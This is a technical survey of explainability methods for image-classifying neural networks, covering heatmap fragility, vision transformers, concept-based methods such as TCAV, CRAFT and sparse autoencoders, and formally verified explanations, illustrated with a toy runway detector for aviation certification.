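Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its heatmap as much as possible without changing the network's label. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found pairs of images that look identical to a person and get the same label from the network but have very different heatmaps. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were all vulnerable.

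*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the attack on heatmaps as pushing an image along the boundary between two classes, whereas the usual attacks on image classifiers push it across. The classifier still assigns the image to the same class, but the direction in which the score changes fastest may turn sharply.

A detector that uses the brighter of two threshold markings shows how. Its score is f = max(a, b), which a ReLU network can compute exactly. Suppose b = 0.500, and a drops from 0.501 to 0.499, perhaps because of noise in the camera:

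| | a = 0.501 | a = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Gradient for a and b | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.501 and 0 | 0 and 0.500 |
| Shapley values, black baseline | 0.251 and 0.250 | 0.2495 and 0.2505 |

The score hardly changes, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients shift all the importance from one marking to the other. Neither result is wrong, because the detector does switch between the markings. Shapley values measure something different and barely change in this example, although the detector still switches abruptly.

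*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) likewise traces such failures to models that lack robustness, and argues that new explanation methods won't be enough unless the models improve too. The 1-Lipschitz constraint is one way to make a model more robust, and in the DEEL experiments it was associated with more consistent explanations for most methods. But it doesn't guarantee a stable gradient map, because it limits how fast the score can change, not how fast the gradient can change. For example, the function max(a, b) is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps where a = b.

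LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE draw random masks, so their heatmaps can differ between runs even when the image and network stay the same. An engineer can separate this variation from instability in the network by repeating the explanation on an unchanged image. If the heatmaps differ, the sampling is causing the variation, and more runs should help.

Natural noise is also not the only danger, because people can build models whose explanations mislead on purpose.

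### Vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods, and found most of these failures, on convolutional networks. A *vision transformer* instead cuts the image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers then use self-attention, which lets each token draw information from all the others. In the original design, an extra token collects the information for the final answer. Grad-CAM relies on each position in the last layer still corresponding to a place in the image, and self-attention can weaken that link.

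*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including a convolutional one and several kinds of transformer, using the same data and settings throughout. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to other networks. Grad-CAM++ broke down under global self-attention, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did badly on a transformer with a simplified "linear" form of attention. Gradient methods did worse on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows.

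On most of the networks, the two Grad-CAM methods did best at placing importance inside a box around the object. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead, they found that most of this advantage came from scoring with boxes. In either case, location scores measure a heatmap's plausibility.

Some methods exist only for transformers. Attention rollout follows the flow of information between tokens by multiplying the attention matrices A of successive layers:

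R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_{L−1}

The identity matrix I accounts for the information that each token keeps. Nishankar and colleagues found rollout very stable but poor at locating objects. The formula helps explain the stability because it contains no class score, so rollout gives the same heatmap whichever class the engineer asks about, much like the failing LRP variants. Rollout also applied to only one of the seven transformers in the comparison.

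*HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a new version of LRP for transformers, reports similar results across 10 architectures and 14 methods. None of the earlier methods was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Faithfulness Correlation, another name for MuFidelity, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined. Nishankar and colleagues also found that this metric barely separated the methods. A manufacturer that replaces a ResNet with a transformer would therefore have to validate the explanation method again, without relying on that metric.

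Newer methods can fail in new ways. Some use optimisation to search for the attribution that best preserves the network's output. The search can succeed by inventing a pattern that triggers the class on its own, whether or not the image contained it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks for this by applying the attribution to a completely black image, in which there is nothing to recognise:

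| Network | Target class reported, unconstrained search | With the proposed constraint |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T (recent convolutional network) | 100% | 0.1% |

The algorithm causes this fault, which affects both old and new architectures. It is easy to miss because such an attribution can score very well on a metric that only checks the output.

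Other researchers change the transformer instead of the explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and tests it with model randomisation. HiT's heatmaps changed a great deal as the weights became random. This rules out the failure seen in Guided Backprop but, for the reasons Binder and colleagues give, doesn't establish that the heatmaps are right.

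*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains two sizes of vision transformer to rely on the same evidence when an image is flipped left to right. The heatmaps became substantially more stable, and accuracy fell slightly. However, if a runway detector relied on grass, this training could make it do so more consistently, because the grass is still beside the runway in the flipped image.

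## Concept-based explanations and their metrics

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts did. If the bright area covers the grass beside the runway, the detector may be responding to the colour green, the texture of mown turf, or the straight border between turf and tarmac, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap can't distinguish between these. A detector that relies on green will be less reliable in a drought, while one that relies on the border may still work in a desert if the tarmac has a clear edge.

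*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) gives the example of a ResNet50 that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap gave no hint why. The paper's method suggested that the network had recognised "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they shovel snow.

These methods look for concepts in a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes to the next one. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that an image contains more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction.

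### TCAV: testing a concept that someone has chosen

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) was the first of these methods. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations f(x) at one layer.
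3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to its boundary is the *concept activation vector* (CAV).
4. For each image x of the class, calculate how fast the class score rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept:

S(x) = ∇h( f(x) ) · v

5. Divide the number of images with a positive S by the number of images. The result is the TCAV score.

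In the fourth step, h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the class score. Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.1), then S = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so more of the concept would raise the class score. If the gradient for another image is (−0.3, 0.1), then S = −0.18 + 0.08 = −0.10, so more of the concept would lower the class score. If S is positive for 78 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.78.

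Only the sign of S counts, so a concept that slightly raises the class score in 78 of 100 images and sharply lowers it in the other 22 also gets 0.78.

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, this test eliminated a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras. However, a score can pass the test without being far from 0.5. With 500 runs, an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would pass easily.

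To compare TCAV scores with a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network remained accurate, it must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. When people judged the same networks from heatmaps, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

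TCAV also helped explain a known error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded level 1 as level 2. At level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more advanced stage.

A CAV can represent anything the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" concept to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. A "grass" concept built from photographs of sunny lawns could likewise partly represent sunshine.

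The greater limitation for certification is that somebody has to choose which concepts to test. As with black-box testing, a cue that nobody thinks of is likely to go unnoticed.

### CRAFT: letting the network supply the concepts

Later methods extract concepts from the activations without being given examples. ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) cuts images into segments, fills the space around each segment with a baseline value, and groups the segments by their activations. The filling can distort the result, as it does in attribution, and each segment can belong to only one group. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) factorises the feature maps instead, but Fel and colleagues object that it treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

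CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) comes from the DEEL project and tries to avoid these problems.

#### Crops and factorisation

The first step is to gather the images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues include the misclassified images because they want to understand the network rather than the labels, and using only correctly classified images could hide biases.

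CRAFT then takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. Since modern networks are often trained on crops, these should resemble the training data more closely than segments surrounded by grey do. The network's activations for the n crops form a table A with one row per crop and one column per neuron. For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions, so the position of the grass within the crop no longer matters.

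Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones:

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Because neither matrix can have negative entries, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

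Suppose a layer has three neurons, and NMF has found the concepts "markings" = (1, 0, 1) and "grass" = (0, 1, 1). A new image has the activations (3, 4, 4). The best non-negative fit is 2 × markings + 3 × grass = (2, 3, 5), which leaves a residue of (1, 1, −1) that neither concept explains.

#### Going back to earlier layers

A network has to separate the classes by its last layer, and it tends to merge the different things that belong to one class as it does so. A single concept in a late layer may therefore combine several simpler ones. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. A vague "airfield" concept might then split into grass, taxiways and lights.

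#### Importance and location

A concept can describe the activations well without affecting the answer. To measure this effect, CRAFT computes each concept's total Sobol index. The calculation is the same as in Sobol attribution, except that the masks change the entries of U instead of image patches and the baseline is zero.

CRAFT can also show where a concept appears in an image. It keeps W fixed and finds the amounts u that best reconstruct the image's activations. The amount of one concept then takes the place of the class score, and an attribution method produces a heatmap for it. Black-box methods simply solve this small fitting problem again for every masked image. White-box methods need the derivative of u with respect to the activations, which is awkward to get because u comes from an iterative solver. CRAFT avoids differentiating through the solver's steps by using the fact that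 the finished solution satisfies a set of equations F = 0. The implicit function theorem then gives

∂(solution)/∂A = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

where ∂₁ is the derivative with respect to the solution and ∂₂ the derivative with respect to A. These maps have the weaknesses of whichever attribution method produces them. The published examples for the class "chain saw" use Grad-CAM, so they are coarse.

#### What the experiments found

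Fel and colleagues tested the importance estimates on 100,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50V2, repeating the test with five random seeds. They removed or added concepts in order of importance and recorded the class score. The score changed more steeply when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score, including when they replaced NMF with three other factorisations. The test suits Sobol indices because they are calculated by removing concepts in much the same way, whereas TCAV measures the effect of very small changes.

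To test whether going back to earlier layers makes concepts more coherent, CRAFT showed people five image crops and asked which one came from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Machine learning experts picked the correct crop in 70% of cases for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The other participants improved from 61% to 67% (p = 0.043). Both results concern plausibility. CRAFT also helped people predict a network's answers in two of three tasks.

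When Fel and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the concepts CRAFT extracted for "chain saw" changed completely and mostly reflected colour. CRAFT therefore passes the model randomisation test.

They acknowledge that finding the exact optimum for NMF is computationally intractable and that different runs can produce different concepts. They saw little variation between runs but cannot guarantee that this will always hold. The method also needs many images of the class, which could be a problem for rare but critical situations.

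### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look like different inventions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that they all solve one problem from signal processing, called *dictionary learning*. The aim is to find a dictionary of concepts V and a table of amounts U such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The methods differ only in their constraints:

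- **K-means clustering (ACE):** each crop contains exactly one concept.
- **Principal component analysis, PCA (some versions of ICE):** the concepts are perpendicular to each other.
- **NMF (CRAFT and ICE):** no amounts or concept entries are negative.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** a small neural network computes the amounts, and only a few of them may differ from zero.

Because the methods share this form, they can be compared with the same metrics. *Relative error* measures how much of the activations the reconstruction misses. *Sparsity* is the share of amounts that are zero, so high sparsity means that a few concepts describe each crop. To assess *stability*, the researchers extract concepts from different subsets of the images, pair the most similar ones and measure the distance between the two concepts in each pair. Two other metrics measure how closely the reconstructions resemble real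 activations, either as a whole distribution or one by one.

On the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, the results were:

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
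| Distance to nearest real activation (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA always has the lowest possible error for a given number of concepts, but its concepts change a lot from one subset to another. Because it captures variation, it can also miss a concept that appears in every image of a class, such as a dog's head. K-means is very stable but can't describe a crop that contains both markings and grass. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise, which seems fair. NMF's error of 0.57 is still large, but PCA's is 0.54, so most of the error comes from using so few concepts, not from NMF itself.

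### Importance as attribution, and a special case

The second step, estimating importance, is attribution with concepts as the inputs. TCAV uses the gradient of the score with respect to a concept, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues derived seven more importance measures from methods such as Integrated Gradients, occlusion, HSIC and RISE. Questions about ordinary attribution, such as which baseline to use, therefore apply to concepts too.

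The fidelity metrics also apply to concepts. *Concept deletion* sets the concept amounts to zero and *concept insertion* restores them, instead of changing pixels. MuFidelity also has a concept version. Scoring conventions vary between papers. *FACE* (2025), which proposes another extraction method, measures the area *over* an accuracy curve for deletion, so a higher score is better in that case.

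In tests on four blocks of a ResNet50, these metrics generally improved towards the end of the network. At the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues could prove that some methods are optimal. From there, the class score is just a weighted sum of the activations, so the concepts can't interact:

score of the reconstruction = Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w) + b

Here w contains the weights of the last layer and b is a constant. Removing concept i lowers the score by uᵢ(vᵢ · w), whichever other concepts are present. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE rank the concepts by this quantity, so they get the best possible results on all three metrics.

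In the three-neuron example, let w = (3, 1, 0) and b = 0. Markings contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and grass contributes 3 × 1 = 3. Deleting markings first gives scores of 9, 3 and 0, with an area of 3.75. Deleting grass first gives 9, 6 and 0, with an area of 5.25. Adding markings first is also the best order for insertion, so the same ranking is best for both metrics, unlike with the toy detector.

Neither of the older importance measures, the gradient and Sobol indices, is among the optimal methods. The gradient leaves out uᵢ, so it doesn't reflect how much of a concept the image contains. It is also identical for every image at this layer, so a TCAV score here can only be 0 or 1. Sobol indices ignore the sign of a contribution, so a concept that lowers the score by 6 ranks above one that raises it by 3, although deletion should remove the second first.

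The theorem makes the penultimate layer attractive for a certification argument because the importance values there are exact for the reconstruction. But CRAFT goes back to earlier layers because late layers merge concepts. An engineer may therefore have to choose between exact importance values for a blended concept and estimated values for a clear one.

#### From one image to a whole class

Fel and colleagues combine importance values for single images into a global explanation. They count how often each concept is the most important one in a class, which they call its *prevalence*, and how often the network is right in those cases, which they call its *reliability*. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

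Calculating a model's accuracy for each main concept could be more useful to an authority than a collection of heatmaps. If a runway detector's accuracy dropped whenever "grass" was the main concept, the applicant would know which images to collect next. However, the calculation needs labelled images that include the failures, so it can't reveal a weakness that no image in the dataset triggers.

### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of repeating the result

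A few dozen concepts per class cannot describe everything in a large vision network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn thousands. An encoder, usually a single layer, turns the activations into a long list of amounts, one for each concept and almost all zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by combining the concepts in those amounts. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the K largest amounts. SAEs train on small batches of data, so they can handle far more images than NMF.

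In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce very different dictionaries. They paired the concepts from two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, the average was 0.54. As a first approximation, they interpreted values near 0.5 as meaning that half the concepts had survived and half were new. The same average would also result if every concept had rotated by 57 degrees. Either way, an engineer who found a "grass" concept in one run might not find it again after retraining the SAE, even though the network had not changed.

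Their remedy restricts where concepts can lie. In an *archetypal* SAE, each concept must be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WC, where each row of W is non-negative and adds up to 1

D is the dictionary, and C contains 32,000 typical activations found by K-means. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each concept move a short distance δ away from such an average. With 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, the results were:

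| Method | Variance explained (%) | Similarity between runs | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The RA-SAE appears to combine the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of NMF. Its distance from real activations is small because the constraint enforces this.

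Fel and colleagues also tested in two ways whether the concepts are meaningful. First, they looked for a concept that points in the same direction as each class's weights in the last layer. With 32,000 concepts for a ResNet, the average alignment was 0.62 for the RA-SAE and 0.31 for the TopK SAE. With only 512 concepts for a ConvNeXt, the same RA-SAE setting did worse than TopK, at 0.12 against 0.17. They call this score "plausibility", but it measures agreement with the network's weights, not with human judgement.

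The second test used collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether one concept switched on for each object. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE reached 95% accuracy and TopK reached 81%. If each collage contains four different objects out of a possible 20, a concept that never switches on would score 80%, only one point below TopK.

#### Stability from a shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, June 2026) challenges the stability result. It points out that every archetypal run began with the same K-means centres and therefore the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs began with random ones. Runs that start with the same dictionary can still agree at the end even if the data did not make them converge.

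They repeated the comparison on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, with random starts for both methods. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence, and after 50 million tokens the average distance from a concept to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for the ordinary TopK SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one.

Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the use of cosine similarity. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, concepts near them have high cosine similarity whatever they represent. For DINOv2, the average similarity between different K-means centres was 0.30 and fell to zero once the mean was subtracted. *Archetypal SAE* reports standardising the activations, which would have solved this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

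The experiment with random starts doesn't show what would happen in a vision model. The objection to the shared start does apply there, because the pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE* sets W to the identity matrix at the beginning of every run. The 0.93 is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can reproduce a dictionary by following the same recipe, though a fixed random seed would make any method reproducible in this sense. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts are the network's own.

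#### Solving for each image again

An SAE's encoder estimates the amount of each concept in a single pass. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead optimises the amounts for every input, as CRAFT does when it fits concepts to a new image. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered both the concepts and their amounts almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Existing SAEs did well with small dictionaries, but the concepts found by a TopK SAE with a dictionary of about 12,000 had a similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones.

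On real activations from two vision and two language models, the new method improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for concepts and 35.9% for amounts, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE, which did not include the archetypal SAE. On the artificial data, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true concepts at 0.90 across methods and settings, which gives some support for using agreement as a sign of correctness. This result applies to runs with different random seeds, and several runs could still agree on the same mistake.

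### Pictures of a concept

Neither a column of W nor a direction in an SAE means anything to a person until somebody illustrates it. The usual way is to show the crops in which the concept is strongest. *Feature visualisation* instead generates a picture. It starts from noise, for example, and adjusts the pixels to increase the network's response to the concept:

x* = argmax [ ⟨g(x), v⟩ · cos( g(x), v ) − R(x) ]

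Here g(x) are the activations, v is the concept, and R penalises unnatural images. Fel and colleagues used this formula to check the concepts from CRAFT. Without a penalty or similar constraint, the resulting image tends to be unrecognisable, especially for deep networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), also partly from Toulouse, describes MACO, a method that splits an image into waves of different frequencies. It keeps the strength of each frequency fixed and changes only the phase, which determines where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The image therefore stays closer to the statistics of natural images.

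Convincing visualisations can still mislead, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines their reliability. One reason for caution is that the formula maximises the response over all possible images. If a direction responds moderately to grass and very strongly to an artificial pattern that no camera will ever record, the visualisation will show the pattern, and an engineer will learn nothing about the grass. Real crops avoid this problem, but they show only the most extreme examples from the dataset.

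### What a named concept proves

NMF and SAEs return lists of numbers, and a person names each direction after looking at some image crops. One person might call a direction "grass" when another would call it "green" or "flat ground". Fel and colleagues acknowledge in *CRAFT* that some concepts are hard to label and that the labels may introduce confirmation bias. They say only what their own chain saw concepts "seem to be".

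A concept's name is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing. If the concept is grass and not green, its amount should stay high when an engineer turns the grass brown, and fall when the engineer replaces it with green-painted concrete. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes a related check that hides parts of a medical image and measures whether the response to a concept changes accordingly. The results varied from concept to concept, so a good result for "markings" would be weak evidence about "grass".

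*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, which had learned no concepts. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, although few of the features reappeared in other runs. A label that fits the examples is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned the concept.

Labelling the concepts correctly doesn't solve the problem of the residue. In the three-neuron example, the real activations (3, 4, 4) give a score of 13, but the reconstruction gives only 9. The residue accounts for the missing 4 points, which is more than the grass contributes. A concept report would list markings and grass, and it could get perfect fidelity scores because concept deletion and insertion start from the reconstruction. The relative error here is 0.27, less than half the 0.57 that Fel and colleagues measured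 for NMF on a ResNet50.

An SAE that explains 89% of the variance may still miss a small signal that the last layer weights heavily. To check for this, evaluators can run the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations and compare its outputs with the original ones for each image.

Rare cues are especially likely to end up in the residue. The factorisation minimises the total error over all crops, so a cue that appears in one crop in a thousand has almost no influence on the 25 concepts it produces. This hardly matters for a photo classifier, but a landing system may have to meet a limit of one failure in ten thousand approaches, and the cue behind such a failure could easily be missing from those concepts.

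## Explanations with formal guarantees

Explanations based on sampling can miss rare cues. RISE tests only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, and an untested mask might reveal a dependence that the heatmap doesn't show. Formal verification instead proves a statement about every input in a defined region, for example that the model gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given image.

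Several groups, many of them in Toulouse, have built explanations on formal proofs. A proof concerns the network itself, so its validity doesn't depend on whether the result looks right to a person. But it holds only within the region it covers, and large networks are very hard to verify.

### EVA: bounds in place of samples

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) introduced EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis) in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. The team included researchers at Airbus, Thales Alenia Space and SNCF.

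EVA relies on bounding a network's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + b, where a can be anything from 0 to 1 and b is 1. Its output then lies between 1 and 3. Passing such ranges from layer to layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each class score, valid for every image in the region. These bounds are often too wide because simple range arithmetic treats neurons as independent. If two neurons both output a, their difference is always 0, but the arithmetic returns a range of −1 to 1.

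The method measures how close the allowed changes δ can bring the network to a different answer. For an image x of class c and a set B of allowed changes, the *adversarial overlap* is

AO(B) = max over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ]

If it is positive, some allowed change flips the decision. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so EVA uses an upper bound, which is the highest possible score of any other class minus the lowest possible score of class c. The importance of a patch u is the drop in this bound when u has to stay as it is:

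EVA(u) = bound on AO(B) − bound on AO(B with u unchanged)

The toy detector has only one score, f, so we say it reports a runway when f is at least 0.5. The overlap is then 0.5 minus the lowest score that fading can produce.

| Patch kept at full strength | Lowest score, fading up to 20% | Importance | Lowest score, fading up to 50% | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | | 0.425 | |
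| Markings | 0.870 | 0.124 | 0.675 | 0.250 |
| Edges | 0.810 | 0.064 | 0.525 | 0.100 |
| Grass | 0.796 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.125 |
| Sky | 0.746 | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |

The edges rank above the grass with slight fading and below it with heavier fading. EVA needs no baseline, but the size of the region can change a ranking in the same way.

#### Results and what the bounds prove

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on three datasets. The table gives EVA's score first and the best score among the other methods second:

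| Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | MuFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.089, 0.185 | 0.736, 0.633 | 0.428, 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.164, 0.171 | 0.290, 0.326 | 0.352, 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 0.070, 0.051 | 0.289, 0.285 | 0.048, 0.154 |

EVA did best on the small MNIST network, where the team could feasibly compute the tightest bounds. When they used the loosest bounding technique on the same network, MuFidelity fell from 0.428 to 0.222.

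On ImageNet, with a VGG-16, Fel and colleagues had to use a hybrid version of their method. It runs randomly altered images through the network up to the penultimate layer, records the range of each activation there, and uses verified bounds only from that layer to the output. Random images can miss the extreme activations, so this version has no guarantee, as they acknowledge. It also took about 65 seconds per image, compared with 12 for RISE.

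Even in the full version, the heatmap's ranking of patches is an estimate, although it involves no sampling. The method does prove that no allowed change can flip the decision if the bound on the overlap is zero or less. But a patch's importance is the difference between two upper bounds, which may be too high by different amounts. If the first is 0.3 too high and the second 0.1 too high, the importance comes out 0.2 too high.

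### Sets of features that settle the decision

An *abductive explanation* has no scores. It is a minimal set S of features that fixes the decision whatever the others are:

for every allowed input x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then x′ gets the same decision as x

"Minimal" means that no feature can leave S without breaking the guarantee.

Suppose that each patch in the toy image can be anything from absent to fully present. No patch lowers the score, so the worst case for a set is that all the other patches are absent:

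| Patches present | Lowest score | Enough for "runway" (0.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.35 | No |
| E, G | 0.30 | No |
| M, E | 0.75 | Yes |
| M, G | 0.60 | Yes |

The abductive explanations are {M, E} and {M, G}. The second exposes a hazard, because the detector would report a runway wherever such markings appeared in a green field, even without edge lines. The grass's Shapley value of 0.25 shows that the grass contributes to the score, but not that markings and grass together are enough for a detection.

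A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can flip the decision if they change. Here these sets are {M} and {E, G}. Snow on the edge lines alone would leave the score at 0.6, so the detector would still report a runway. Snow on both the edge lines and the grass would lower the score to 0.35, so the detector would miss the runway.

#### Searching for a minimal set

The usual search starts with all the features in the set, then frees one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the decision still holds. If it doesn't, the feature goes back into the set.

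The explanation depends on the order in which the search frees features. If the toy search frees the grass before the edges, it returns {M, E}, and the engineer never learns that the grass could have replaced the edges. Finding every abductive explanation would solve this problem, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Each verifier query can also take a long time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge similar neurons to get a smaller network whose output ranges enclose the original outputs. Any set that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a query, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. This cut the average time per image from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on photographs of German traffic signs.

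Two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, look for sufficient sets by sampling. When checked, at most 25% of the sets they found on MNIST were sufficient, and at most 3% on CIFAR-10. This is a strict test, because a single counterexample anywhere in the region makes a set fail, and both methods aim only for nearly sufficient sets.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, a paper from Airbus, IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University, free many pixels at once. Separate checks can't justify this. In the toy detector, either the edges or the grass can go, but not both. FAME therefore computes a bound on how much each pixel could favour another class, and frees a batch only if the sum of these bounds cannot overturn the decision. It then repeats the calculation with tighter bounds. The comparison is with VeriX+, the leading earlier method:

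| Network | VeriX+: pixels in set | Seconds | FAME: pixels in set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME's sets are always sufficient, but they may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could remove. For the convolutional digit network, an exact final step reduced the set from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the total time to 34 seconds.

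#### Irrelevant only to faint noise

In these experiments the free pixels could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, or 5% and 1% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1. A pixel outside the set is therefore irrelevant only to faint noise, and the network may still depend on it heavily. The toy detector shows how much this matters:

| Patches can fade by up to | Abductive explanations |
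|---|---|
| 20% | The empty set |
| 50% | {M}, {E} and {G} |
| 100% | {M, E} and {M, G} |

When patches can fade by up to 20%, no allowed change can flip the decision, so no patch has to stay the same and the explanation is empty. The more robust a detector is, the less we learn from its abductive explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues report averages only for images whose label is not robust. The hazard is clear only when patches can disappear completely, but bounds get looser as the region grows, so these large changes are also the hardest to verify.

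### The logical case against Shapley values

Abductive explanations also provide a standard for judging heatmaps. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In the toy detector, only the sky is irrelevant, and its Shapley value is zero, as one would hope. But Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values don't always agree with relevance.

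Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small example with two on/off features, here called A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 1.5 |
| off | off | −0.5 |

Suppose both features are on. The output is 1 whenever A is on, so {A} is the only abductive explanation and B is irrelevant. The Shapley values here use the average output over all values of the unknown features instead of a baseline. That average is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only A is known, 1.25 if only B is known, and 1 if both are. Learning A first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so A's Shapley value, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Learning B first raises the average by 0.5 and learning it second changes nothing, so B's Shapley value is 0.25. The Shapley values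 therefore assign all the importance to B, although A alone determines the output in this case.

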